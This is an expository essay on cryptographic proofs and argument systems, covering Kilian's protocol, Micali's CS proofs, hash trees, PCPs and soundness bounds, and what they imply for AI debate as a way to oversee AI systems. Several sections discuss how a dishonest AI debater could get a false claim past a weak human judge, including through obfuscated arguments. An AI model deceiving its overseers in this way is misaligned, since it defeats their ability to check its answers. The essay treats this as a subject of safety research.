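# Cryptographic argument systems and what they show about AI debate

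## Proofs, arguments and debates: who is assumed to be limited

An argument system is a cryptographic protocol in which one party, the prover, tries to convince a weaker party, the verifier, which checks the claim and decides whether to accept it. Its guarantee against false claims holds only if the prover has limited computing power. AI debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems, in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, usually a human. Both ideas grew out of the study of interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science, and share its roles of prover and verifier. In a debate, the debaters are two provers with opposed claims, and the judge is the verifier.

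### Provers, verifiers and polynomial time

"Weaker" here means having less time to compute. Computer scientists count the steps an algorithm takes as a function of the length n of its input. They call the algorithm polynomial-time if the count stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to finish in practice. Computer scientists usually use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

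The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm can answer. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a witness, that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For example, the question of whether a large number has a divisor below some bound is in NP. Nobody knows a fast way to find such a divisor, but anyone can check a proposed divisor by dividing.

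In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, which replaces the written witness with a conversation. Micali's *Computationally-Sound Proofs* describes it as a game between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier limited to polynomial time, both of whom may toss coins. The game must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. It must also be sound, meaning that the verifier accepts a false claim only with small probability, whatever the prover does.

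### One changed quantifier

The phrase "whatever the prover does" has two readings, and the difference between proofs and arguments lies there.

- Statistical soundness: for every false claim x and every prover P*, the verifier accepts x with probability at most ε.
- Computational soundness: for every false claim x and every polynomial-time prover P*, the verifier accepts x with probability at most ε.

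Here ε is a small number the designer chooses. In the computational case, the designer also has to set a security parameter, such as key length, high enough for the bound to hold. A protocol with statistical soundness is a proof system, and one with only computational soundness is an argument system.

The second definition considers only provers that run in polynomial time, so it allows convincing proofs of false claims to exist as long as nobody can feasibly find one. Micali writes of his own construction, the CS proof: "False CS proofs may exist, but they will 'never' be found."

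*Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, 1988) describes a protocol that shows how a false proof can exist but be too hard for the prover to find. The prover, Peggy, wants to convince a verifier, Vic, that she knows values that make a logical formula true, without revealing them. They draw the formula as a circuit of logic gates, each with its truth table. In every round, Peggy scrambles the tables and commits to the scrambled entries, as if she had written them on the floor and covered them with opaque tape. Vic then picks one of two challenges at random. Either Peggy removes all the tape and shows that she scrambled genuine tables, or she uncovers one row in each table and shows that the rows fit together and give the output "true". If she doesn't know suitable values, she can prepare for one challenge but not both. Her chance of passing k rounds is then at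 most 1 in 2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

All of this depends on the tape, so Peggy needs a mathematical substitute for messages sent over a wire. One substitute in the paper uses squares modulo a large number N, which are the remainders left when squares are divided by N. Vic supplies N and a number s, and convinces Peggy that s is the square of some t, which he keeps secret. To commit to 0, Peggy picks a random y and sends y². To commit to 1, she sends y²s. Either way Vic sees a random square, from which he can learn nothing however long he computes. But if Peggy discovers t, she can open the same message as either 0 or 1, because y² also equals (y/t)²s. She could then meet every challenge, even for a formula that no values make true.

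Discovering t amounts to factoring N, and nobody knows how to factor large numbers quickly. Vic is therefore protected only by Peggy's inability to find a square root while the protocol is running. Finding one afterwards doesn't help her. If Peggy claims to have proved a theorem T, Brassard and colleagues say Vic can be sure, without any unproved assumption, that she has "either a proof of T or hot results on integer factoring".

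### Where the word "argument" came from

David Chaum arrived at the relaxed notion in the mid-1980s, as did Gilles Brassard and Claude Crépeau, working independently of him. Chaum assumed that the prover had limited computing power and the verifier had unlimited power, because he cared most about keeping the prover's secret safe permanently. Brassard and Crépeau assumed that both were limited. The 1988 paper brought the two approaches together.

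*Sorting out zero-knowledge* (Brassard and Crépeau, 1990) opens with the apparent contradiction that led to the new vocabulary. One theorem implied that a protocol of the kind just described, if it hid the prover's secret perfectly, would overturn the widely held belief that the polynomial hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse. Another theorem, which Brassard and Crépeau had proved with Chaum, showed that such a protocol existed. Both were correct, because the first applied to provers with unlimited computing power and the second to provers with limited power. Brassard and Crépeau proposed keeping "proof" for the first setting and using "argument" for the second. The term had already appeared in print, as "argued", in the title of *Everything in NP can be argued in perfect zero-knowledge* (Brassard, Crépeau and Yung). Brassard and Crépeau objected strongly to "pseudo-proof", which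 some colleagues preferred.

Brassard and Crépeau called a protocol an argument whenever the verifier's trust in it must ultimately rest on an assumption. Their list of possible assumptions included the laws of quantum physics and a ban on communication between two provers. Usage has since narrowed to assumptions about computing power.

In the 1980s, cryptographers accepted the weaker guarantee to get secrecy. The protocol with the taped bits hides Peggy's values even from a Vic with unlimited time, which a statistically sound protocol for such claims probably cannot do. A few years later, Kilian's protocol relied on the same weaker guarantee to make the conversation very short.

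### Debate and its reach

People can train an AI system by judging what it produces, but this fails once the output is too complicated for them to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game to address this problem. Two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a human decides which system said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each system to win as often as it can.

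"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of attack and defence that two capable opponents picked out, not everything relevant to the choice. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as an empirical claim.

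"AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H and gives the debaters unlimited computing power, to find out which questions debate could settle in principle. Under these assumptions, debate can settle harder questions when the debaters make more statements.

With no debaters, H answers the question q alone, which covers P. With one debater, who supplies a statement x, the answer is "yes" if some x makes H accept, which covers NP. With two, Alice says x, Bob replies y, and H decides who wins. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when there is an x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1. Every further statement adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory,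 however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger, though no one has proved this.

That last step is a textbook theorem, which the paper illustrates with an example. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below 2ⁿ. The judge can quickly test whether one number is prime, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to test.

1. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. The count for the upper half follows by subtraction.
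2. If her total is false, at least one of the two half-counts must be false too, since they add up to it. Bob names a half that is false.
3. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob names a false quarter, and so on.
4. After n halvings a single number is left. The judge tests whether it is prime and so learns whether Alice lied.

If Alice's total is right, she gives the true count for each range, and Bob has no false count to point to. If her total is wrong, Bob can trace the error down to a single number, whatever counts she makes up. At n = 100, a hundred halvings and one primality test replace about 10³⁰ primality tests.

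The same trick works for any computation with limited memory. A machine with S bits of memory has at most 2ˢ states, so it either stops within that many steps or loops forever. Alice states the machine's state at the midpoint and at the end, Bob names the half that contains an error, and they repeat this on that half. After about S rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge carries out.

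Perfect play is demanding, though. An honest Alice needs the exact state of the machine halfway through a computation that may run for 2ˢ steps, and an honest Bob needs to know which half contains the false claim. Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies and do not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that a weak judge need not be the bottleneck.

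### How much the judge must read

The judge in the 2018 theorem may have to read the whole debate, and a "polynomially long" debate can be far longer than a person will read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the bits of the input and transcript that the judge has to read. Its main tool is cross-examination. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes out the judge's own computation gate by gate, and Bob either accepts it or points to one gate he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then the gate's stated output and two inputs, and checks the gate. If the computation has m gates, the pointer is log₂ m bits long, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits in total.

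Since m is polynomial in the input length n, the number of bits the judge reads grows only like log n. The paper also proves the converse, that any problem a debate can settle with so little reading lies in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with the help of a fixed advice string for each input length. The judge can therefore read only this many bits and still settle every problem that debate could settle before. The judge can't do much better, because answering a question that depends on all n bits of its input requires reading at least log₂ n bits, and tossing coins saves about three bits at most.

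For an input of a million bits, the paper gives a figure of around 20, which is the lower bound, log₂ of a million. If the judge's computation took n² gates, the upper bound would be about 43, which is also tiny. But the paper still assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and it lists limited debaters among its open problems.

### Human judgment as a black box

Alice can write out the judge's computation gate by gate only because the judge is a known algorithm. No such algorithm is known for a human judge, so *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgment as an oracle, a black box O that takes a question u, written as a string of bits, and returns O(u), which is 0 or 1, in a single step. The debaters and the judge are algorithms that can query O but cannot see how it works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator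 Debate* (2025), by the same three authors, keeps this oracle, as does *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the 2023 paper, gives the example of a researcher who asks an AI system to review the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn, and to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. The instructions are the algorithm, and each question of the form "is this flaw clear?" is a call to the oracle. A debater consults the oracle by predicting what a person would say, based on its training. A person has to answer the judge's calls, and only these count as human effort.

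The black box also explains why a second debater is useful. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single unlimited prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true PSPACE claim, so the 2018 result might seem to gain nothing from competition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Shamir's theorem becomes false once the computation may consult an arbitrary black box. Two competing provers still make efficient checking possible in that setting.

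### Three costs

The 2018 model counts only the judge's time. The 2023 definition separates the judge's time and oracle calls from the honest debater's running time, and puts no limit on the dishonest debater's. This leaves three quantities to keep apart: the time and human answers the verifier needs, the computation needed to win when arguing for the truth, and the computation needed to get a falsehood accepted. Micali compares the first two with the work of simply finding the answer. Checking should take far less work than that, and proving not much more.

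The models differ in the computing power they give to each party:

| Model | Verifier | Honest side | Liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof (1985) | polynomial time | unlimited | unlimited |
| Argument, as Brassard and Crépeau set it up | polynomial time | polynomial time, with the witness already in hand | polynomial time |
| Debate (2018) | polynomial time | unlimited | unlimited |

Real AI systems have limited computing power whichever side they argue, so debate cannot stay in the bottom row of this table. In cryptography, moving from the first row to the second does not hurt an honest prover, because only a cheating one would need to factor N. An honest Peggy knows her values before the conversation begins and only has to scramble tables and open commitments, which takes little computation.

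An honest debater may have no such head start. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to work out which half of Alice's count is false, and the best known algorithm for counting the primes below 2ⁿ takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. If Bob can't do that much computation, he may lose to a false total. Researchers have since described obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can feasibly locate the flaw. A limit on computation constrains both the liar and the person trying to expose the lie, so in a debate it could help either the judge or the liar.

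## How Kilian's protocol works and why a limited liar cannot beat it

In Kilian's protocol, a limit on computation hinders only a prover who lies. *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments* (Kilian, 1992) described the first succinct argument, in which the prover convinces the verifier of an NP claim while sending far fewer bits than the witness contains. The protocol combines a probabilistically checkable proof, which is a proof written in a special format, with a hash tree, which commits the prover to a long text through one short value.

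### Proofs that a verifier can spot-check

Spot checks work badly on ordinary proofs, because a verifier who reads three random lines will almost certainly miss a single wrong line in a million. A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a longer, more redundant version of the proof in which a false claim causes errors throughout.

The prover turns the claim x and the witness w into a string Π of ℓ symbols. The verifier uses coin tosses to choose q positions, reads the symbols there, and accepts or rejects. If the claim is true and the prover has written the string correctly, the verifier always accepts. Statistical soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most p, whatever the string is.

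A small example shows how redundancy spreads an error. The three-bit witness 101 can be encoded as a table with one entry for each of the eight subsets of its positions. An entry is 1 if the witness has an odd number of ones at those positions and 0 otherwise. The entry for {1, 2} is 1, for instance, and the entry for {1, 3} is 0. Changing one bit of the witness changes four of the eight entries. In general, the tables for two different witnesses disagree in exactly half of their entries.

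The verifier can also test whether a string is such a table. It picks two random subsets and reads their entries, along with the entry for the set of positions in exactly one of them. In a genuine table, these three entries always add up to an even number. A string that nearly always passes this test must agree with some genuine table nearly everywhere.

This table is the core of the Hadamard PCP, which adds similar entries for products of two witness bits so that the verifier can test whether the witness fits the claim. The length of the Hadamard PCP grows exponentially with the length of the witness. Rothblum and Vadhan, in *Are PCPs Inherent in Efficient Arguments?*, contrast it with the PCPs of the PCP theorem, which are only polynomially long. These shorter PCPs are much more complicated to construct, but the verifier still reads only a constant number of positions, however long the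 proof is.

In debate, the second debater has to know where the error is, as Bob had to know which half of Alice's count was false in the prime-counting debate. With a PCP, nobody has to know this, because random reading will probably hit an error.

A PCP alone does not give a short protocol. If the prover sends the whole string, the message is longer than the witness. If the prover sends only the symbols that the verifier asks for, a liar can look at the positions first and make up symbols that pass the test. The PCP guarantee covers only strings that were complete before the verifier chose its positions, so the prover has to fix the string before then without sending it.

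### Fixing a long string with one short value

A hash function maps a long input to a short output. Suppose it maps 512-bit inputs to 256-bit outputs. There are 2⁵¹² inputs and only 2²⁵⁶ outputs, so there must be many pairs of different inputs with the same output, called collisions. Collision resistance is the assumption that no feasible computation finds one.

For any fixed function, there is a short program that prints a collision, even if nobody knows which program it is. Cryptographers therefore work with a family of functions and use a random key to select one. A liar cannot have prepared a collision in advance, because the verifier has only just chosen the key.

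A hash tree extends this to strings of any length. For four bits x₁ to x₄ and a hash function H, the prover computes H(x₁, x₂) and H(x₃, x₄), then hashes these two values together and sends only the result, called the root. To open position 3 later, the prover reveals x₃ along with a certificate consisting of x₄ and H(x₁, x₂). The verifier computes H(x₃, x₄), hashes it with H(x₁, x₂), and checks that the result equals the root. Each doubling of the string's length adds one level to the tree and one hash to every certificate.

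Suppose a liar opens the same position once as 0 and once as 1, and both certificates pass the check. The two chains of hashes begin with different inputs and end at the same root. Somewhere on the way up, two different inputs must therefore have given the same output, which is a collision. Anyone who holds both openings can find it by comparing the chains level by level.

### The four messages

Kilian's protocol puts these pieces together as follows.

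1. The verifier picks a random hash key and sends it.
2. The prover writes out the PCP string, builds the hash tree over it and sends the root.
3. The verifier tosses coins and sends the outcome, which determines the positions to read.
4. The prover sends the symbols at those positions, each with its certificate.

The verifier accepts if every certificate leads to the root and the symbols pass the PCP test. *Untangling the Security of Kilian’s Protocol* (Chiesa, Dall’Agnol and colleagues, 2024) notes that the opening message is unnecessary if a trusted party publishes a shared key. The verifier sends only random values and keeps no secrets, which later allowed Micali to remove the interaction.

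Suppose the PCP string has 2⁴⁰ bits (128 GiB) and the hashes are 256 bits long. Every bit lies 40 levels below the root, so its certificate is 40 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1,280 bytes. If one PCP test reads three positions and rejects a false claim with probability at least one half, then eighty independent tests, all sent in the same message, accept a false claim with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁰. They read 240 positions, whose certificates take about 300 KB in total. The string is roughly 450,000 times larger. Doubling its length would add less than 8 KB to the certificates.

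The verifier computes about 9,600 hashes, a trivial amount of work. The honest prover needs far more computation, because it has to write the string and compute about a trillion hashes. But each step is routine for a prover who has the witness, and none requires finding a collision.

### Turning a successful liar into a collision

The soundness proof is a reduction that turns any prover that often gets a false claim accepted into an algorithm that finds collisions. Its main tool is rewinding. A cheating prover is a program, so the reduction can save a copy of its memory at some point and restart it from there with a different message. A real verifier cannot do this, but it does not need to, since the reduction serves only to prove that such a limited liar cannot exist.

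Chiesa and colleagues carry it out in these steps.

1. Run the cheating prover until it sends the root, and save its state.
2. Set up a blank string of ℓ positions.
3. Toss fresh coins, send them to the prover and look at the openings. If all the certificates are valid, copy the opened symbols into the string. Otherwise discard the run.
4. Restore the saved state and repeat step 3 until there have been N runs.

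Now let the prover face the real verifier's coins, again starting from the saved state. If the verifier accepts, at least one of three things has happened:

- The reconstructed string passes the same PCP test. The claim is false, so this has probability at most p, however the string came about.
- The prover has opened some position to a symbol that differs from the recorded one. The reduction then holds two conflicting openings, and so a collision.
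- The prover has opened a position that is still blank in the reconstructed string.

The last case is unlikely if N is large. For a given position, let δ be the probability that a random run reads it and the prover opens it validly. The position stays blank through N runs and then appears in the next one with probability δ(1 − δ)ᴺ. This is never more than 1/N, because a position with large δ has almost certainly been filled already, and one with small δ rarely comes up in the final run. Summing over all ℓ positions, the probability of the last case is at most ℓ/N. For any ε > 0, choosing N = ℓ/ε makes this bound equal to ε.

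Chiesa and colleagues arrive at the following bound for a liar that runs for t steps:

Probability of accepting a false claim ≤ p + c(T) + ε, where T is about (ℓ/ε) · t.

Here c(T) is the highest probability that any program running for T steps has of producing two conflicting openings. If t, ℓ and 1/ε are polynomial in the relevant length, then T is polynomial too, and collision resistance makes c(T) negligible. A polynomial-time liar therefore does hardly better against Kilian's protocol than an unlimited liar does against the PCP.

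The factor ℓ/ε comes from rewinding. For the string of 2⁴⁰ bits and an ε of one in a thousand, the reduction needs about 10¹⁵ runs. Each run reveals several symbols, but this number can't in general be divided by q. Chiesa and colleagues explain that a PCP may read almost all of its q symbols from the same positions every time, so the reduction has already seen most of the symbols that a new run opens.

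For some claims, the PCP string is too long to reconstruct. *Universal Arguments and their Applications* (Barak and Goldreich, 2008) constructs one protocol for every claim of the form "program M accepts input x within t steps". Because t can be written in few digits, it can be exponentially larger than the claim, and the PCP string grows with t. An algorithm that rebuilds the whole string is too slow to contradict ordinary collision resistance, so earlier analyses assumed that collisions are hard to find even for circuits of subexponential size. Barak and Goldreich kept Kilian's construction almost unchanged but derived a collision finder much smaller than the string. Their proof requires a PCP for which one can efficiently pick random coins that make the verifier read a chosen position, so that the finder can return to that position without rebuilding the rest of the string.

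Under their definition, the honest prover may run for longer on some true claims than any liar is allowed to run, a consequence they call "strange-looking". The honest prover never meets such a claim in their own applications, but limiting the liar's time does not automatically limit the honest prover's time in the same way.

### Extracting the witness

Soundness guarantees only that a false claim rarely gets through, and sometimes the verifier needs more. Suppose a company stores a large database for a client, who keeps only its hash. The company reports an answer and argues that some database with this hash gives that answer. Since collisions exist, the claim may well be true of an unrelated database. The client wants to know that the company has a database with this hash that gives the answer, because by collision resistance that database must be the client's own.

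Knowledge soundness provides this by requiring an algorithm, the extractor, that can compute a valid witness from any prover that convinces the verifier, except with small probability. A prover therefore "has" a witness if one can compute it from the prover's program with moderate extra work.

The rewinding procedure provides the first step in extracting a witness. When the claim is true and the prover convincing, it recovers a PCP string that passes the test about as often as the prover does. Many PCPs come with their own extractor, which turns any string that passes often enough into a witness. In the parity table, bit i of the witness is the difference between the entry for a random subset and the entry for the same subset with position i added or removed. Even if a few entries in the table are wrong, these two are probably correct. Chiesa and colleagues obtain an extractor for Kilian's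 protocol that takes about (ℓ/ε) · t steps, with the same bound as before but with the PCP's knowledge error in place of p.

No single conversation contains the witness, which may be far too long to fit in one. Recovering it takes many runs with independent random positions, because even many accepted conversations might all cover the same small part of the string. Schnorr's protocol, a standard way of proving that one knows a secret number, is simpler because any two accepted conversations with the same first message but different challenges reveal the secret.

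Rothblum and Vadhan found that arguments can also be converted back into PCPs. Their construction applies to any argument system whose soundness rests on a cryptographic tool, such as a hash function, through a reduction that uses the liar only as a black box. The PCP string is a table of the prover's replies to every possible message. The PCP verifier looks up replies in this table as it runs first the argument's verifier and then the reduction. It accepts if the argument's verifier accepts and the reduction fails to break the cryptographic tool.

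If the claim is false, any table that convinces the argument's verifier makes the reduction succeed, so every table fails one of the two checks. The new system therefore has statistical soundness. Rothblum and Vadhan take the result as evidence that efficient arguments need PCPs in some form. They leave open a few ways around it, such as reductions that inspect the liar's code or consult the liar a very large number of times.

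### What an unlimited prover does instead

The hash tree does not commit a liar with unlimited time to any PCP string. The liar can send any 256-bit value as the root without writing a PCP string. Once it receives the positions, it works out which bits would pass the test. For each bit it needs a certificate, which in the example is a list of 40 hashes leading from that bit to the root already sent.

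The liar can choose any values for these 40 hashes, and the verifier checks each certificate separately. There are 2¹⁰²⁴⁰ possible certificates for each bit and only 2²⁵⁶ possible roots. Unless the hash function behaves very strangely, an enormous number of certificates will match the root for either bit. The liar tries certificates until one matches, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. It can therefore open every position as 0 or 1, after seeing which answer it needs.

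The PCP is as strong as before, but its guarantee covers only strings that are complete before the verifier picks its positions, and this liar never had one. A vast number of 2⁴⁰-bit strings share the same 256-bit root, so the root alone cannot identify one of them. It commits the prover to a single string only because finding a second way to open the root takes too long.

To open even one position to two different values, the liar must find a hash collision. For an ideal 256-bit hash, this takes about 2¹²⁸ evaluations. A machine computing a billion billion hashes per second would need around ten trillion years.

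### Why short proofs cannot also resist unlimited liars

Goldreich and Håstad's *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication* (1997) gives strong reasons to think that no protocol as short as Kilian's has statistical soundness. Their idea is that anyone can work out the result of a short enough conversation without a prover.

All possible conversations about a given claim form a tree whose nodes are partial conversations. A finished conversation has the value 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. If the verifier speaks next, the node's value is the average of the values that the verifier's possible messages lead to, weighted by the probability of each message. If the prover speaks next, the node's value is the largest value that any of the prover's messages leads to. The value at the top is the probability that the best possible prover gets the verifier to accept.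 In a proof system with an error of one third, this probability is at least 2/3 for a true claim and at most 1/3 for a false one, so computing it shows whether the claim is true.

If the two parties exchange at most c bits, there are at most 2ᶜ⁺¹ partial conversations. The verifier may have too many possible sequences of coin tosses to list, but Goldreich and Håstad show that a random sample of about c · 2ᶜ sequences gives nearly the right acceptance probability for every prover strategy at once. A randomized algorithm can therefore decide the claim in time 2^O(c) multiplied by a polynomial in the length n of the claim.

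Under a strong form of collision resistance, Kilian's protocol needs only polylogarithmic communication, meaning c grows no faster than some fixed power of log n. If c is (log n)², for example, then 2ᶜ is n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. A statistically sound protocol this short would give every problem in NP an algorithm with roughly that running time. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

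The same calculation does not work for Kilian's protocol. The value at the top of the tree assumes the best possible prover, which can find whatever certificates it needs, so the value is close to 1 whether the claim is true or false.

For some problems, the prover can send very few bits if the verifier is allowed to send long messages. For example, a verifier can test whether two networks have different structures by secretly choosing one, shuffling the labels of its nodes, and asking the prover which network the result came from. An unlimited prover can always tell if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The prover sends a single bit, although nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem.

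Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002), in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, showed that the hardest problems in NP are unlikely to allow anything similar. They proved that if a prover can establish "yes" answers to a problem by sending b bits, then a constant-round interactive proof can establish the "no" answers, with complexity exponential only in b. If log n bits from the prover were enough for all of NP, the "no" answers to every NP problem would therefore have efficient proofs with a few rounds. For instance, a prover could quickly convince a verifier that a formula has no solution. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse. With polylogarithmically many bits, the conclusion is somewhat weaker but still implausible.

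Barak and Goldreich give another reason, which applies to a single protocol that handles every NP claim within one fixed polynomial limit on communication. An optimal prover for such a protocol needs only about as much memory as the conversation is long. If the protocol were statistically sound, one fixed polynomial amount of memory would be enough to solve every problem in NP. Barak and Goldreich conclude that computational soundness "seems unavoidable" in such systems.

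### How much security the reduction guarantees

The reduction shows that the protocol is secure if the hash is long enough, but a designer also needs to know how long it must be. Kilian gave only an informal analysis, and Barak and Goldreich's detailed analysis covers only PCPs with special properties. In *On the Security of Succinct Interactive Arguments from Vector Commitments*, Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2024) proved the bound p + c(T) + ε for every PCP and worked through an example.

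They ask for an error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰ against liars that run for about 2⁶⁰ steps. The PCP has 2³⁰ symbols and an error p of 2⁻⁴², and they also set ε to 2⁻⁴². With the constant from their proof, T is 4 · (2³⁰ / 2⁻⁴²) · 2⁶⁰, or 2¹³⁴. Against an ideal hash of λ bits, a program running for T steps finds a collision with probability at most about T²/2^λ, or 2^(268−λ). A 309-bit hash lowers this bound to 2⁻⁴¹, and adding p and ε gives a total of exactly 2⁻⁴⁰.

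The required length falls to about 160 bits if we treat the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function that returns an independent random output for every new query. The liar then has to query the oracle for every hash in the tree, so the analyst can read the PCP string from these queries in a single run, without rewinding. The bound becomes p plus roughly t²/2^λ, without the factor ℓ/ε. At 160 bits, the rewinding analysis gives no guarantee against such a liar.

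The difference is just as large in the earlier example, with a string of 2⁴⁰ bits and 256-bit hashes. Against a liar limited to 2⁶⁰ steps, the rewinding bound is about 1 in 90,000 with the best choice of ε, while the random-oracle bound is essentially the 2⁻⁸⁰ of the PCP tests. The rewinding bound is weaker because of the proof method, not because of any known attack, and it assumes only collision resistance. Real hash functions are not random oracles, and some useful ones have an algebraic structure that makes them poor substitutes for one.

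Later in 2024, Chiesa and colleagues reduced the overhead of rewinding in *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* by measuring a program's average running time instead of its maximum. The PCP's guarantee holds for every string, so the algorithm that reconstructs the string doesn't have to be fast. It can go through all possible coin tosses and record the prover's most frequent answer at each position. Only the collision finder has to be efficient. It takes a position that the prover has just opened and reruns the prover with other coin tosses that make the verifier read the same position. It stops when it finds a conflicting answer or after about log(q/ε) agreeing ones.

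The overhead then grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, although the collision term in the bound is multiplied by q. The method does not yield an efficient extractor, because the string now takes too long to reconstruct. It therefore improves the guarantee that the claim is true but not the guarantee that the prover has a witness.

Chiesa and colleagues also studied how far such bounds can improve. They built a version of Kilian's protocol that is at most as secure as Schnorr's identification scheme, in which a person logs in by running Schnorr's protocol. For average running times, their bound for this version nearly matches the best one known for Schnorr's scheme. For maximum running times, the best proven error for Schnorr's scheme is about the square root of t²/2^λ, while theirs is larger, at about ℓ^(2/3) times the cube root. Any proof that brought the error of Kilian's protocol below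 the square root in general would also improve on the best known analysis of Schnorr's scheme, which is itself an open problem.

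## CS proofs and the liar's budget

Kilian's protocol convinces only the verifier who takes part in it, because a prover who knew the positions in advance could have forged the transcript. Micali wanted a short written proof of any computation that anyone could check at any time. His CS proof (short for "computationally sound proof") removes the conversation by letting a hash function choose the positions. A lying prover can then keep trying in private, so the guarantee depends on how many attempts it has the computing power to make.

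### A short proof for every computation

The honest prover in Kilian's protocol starts with a witness, but Micali points out that finding a witness can be much harder than finding the answer. An algorithm might decide a problem in NP in n^(log n) steps without producing a witness, while finding a witness takes 2ⁿ steps. For n = 100, those are about 10¹³ and 10³⁰ steps. The prover would then know that the claim is true but have no feasible way to show it.

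Micali therefore puts every claim into the form "program M, given input x, outputs y after t steps". The prover's work may be at most polynomial in the security parameter k, the length of the claim and t. The verifier's work must be polynomial in k and the length of the claim. Because the claim contains t only as a written number, a run of 2⁶⁰ steps adds just 61 binary digits to its length.

The prover's evidence is a record of the machine's state after every step of the computation. Every computation leaves such a record, so the prover needs no witness. For example, a program that tries every possible solution to a formula and finds none leaves a record showing that the formula has no solution. The prover can turn this record into a short CS proof, although short proofs with statistical soundness probably don't exist for such claims.

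Micali calls it a paradox that a limited prover can prove more than an unlimited one. An unlimited prover in an interactive proof can convince a polynomial-time verifier only of claims in PSPACE. With a suitable k, a CS prover can convince such a verifier of the result of any exponential-time computation, and most researchers believe these computations cover more than PSPACE. He explains that a powerful prover may be an ally or an enemy, and a verifier can safely accept more from a prover whose power to deceive is limited.

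Accepting a CS proof therefore requires a belief about its origin. Micali imagines someone finding the bits of a CS proof drawn in the sand on a beach. Wind and waves might have produced them, but the universe has had only a few billion years to do so. If k is high enough, that is far too little time for a false proof to have turned up.

### Letting a hash choose the positions

In Kilian's protocol, the verifier's only job after sending the hash key is to toss coins and announce the result. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had found a way to do without such a message in 1986, when they designed a digital signature scheme. They replaced the verifier's random message with a hash of the message that the prover had just sent. Cryptographers now call this the Fiat–Shamir transformation, and Micali used the same idea with one hash function for the tree and another for the coin tosses:

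1. The prover runs M on x and records the whole computation.
2. It converts the record into a PCP string, builds a hash tree over the string and obtains the root.
3. It applies the other hash function to the claim and the root. The output takes the place of the verifier's coin tosses and determines which positions to read.
4. It publishes the root and the symbols at those positions, each with its certificate from the tree.

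The verifier recomputes the positions from the root, then checks the certificates and runs the PCP test as before.

As in Kilian's protocol, the liar has to fix the string before it learns the positions. The positions depend on the root, so if the liar changes a symbol to suit them, both the root and the positions change.

Micali's proof treats both hash functions as random oracles. The liar can then learn the positions for a root only by querying the oracle, and it can predict the answer no better than it could predict a real verifier's coin tosses. In this model the proof needs no unproved assumption. It limits the number of queries the liar makes but not its running time, so the guarantee would hold even if P equaled NP. In that case, collision-resistant hash functions could not exist, and Kilian's protocol would lose its protection.

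### Each new root is another attempt

In the earlier example, the PCP string has 2⁴⁰ bits, and the eighty tests accept a false claim with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁰. The liar writes a string, computes the root and queries the oracle for the positions. If the symbols there fail the tests, no one else sees the failure, and the liar can change any single bit of the string and recompute the 40 hashes between that bit and the root. The oracle then returns a new random set of positions for the new root.

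After t attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is at most t · 2⁻⁸⁰. For t = 2⁶⁰ this is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A machine that computes a billion billion hashes per second computes 2⁶⁰ in just over a second. If each attempt took one hash, the same machine would make 2⁸⁰ attempts in two weeks, and by then it would probably have found a false proof.

The liar can also attack the tree by looking for collisions. Chiesa and Yogev, in *Tight Security Bounds for Micali’s SNARGs*, give the bound that earlier analyses had reached for both attacks together (a SNARG is a succinct non-interactive argument):

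Probability of accepting a false claim ≤ t · p + 4t²/2^λ.

Here p is the error of the PCP test, λ is the length of the hash in bits and t is the number of queries to the oracle. With 256-bit hashes and 2⁶⁰ queries, the collision term is 2⁻¹³⁴, which is negligible next to the t · p term of 2⁻²⁰. A longer hash would therefore barely reduce the error, so the designer has to make the PCP test stricter. Increasing the number of tests from 80 to 140 brings t · p back down to 2⁻⁸⁰. The 140 tests read 420 positions, so the proof grows from about 300 KB to about 540 KB.

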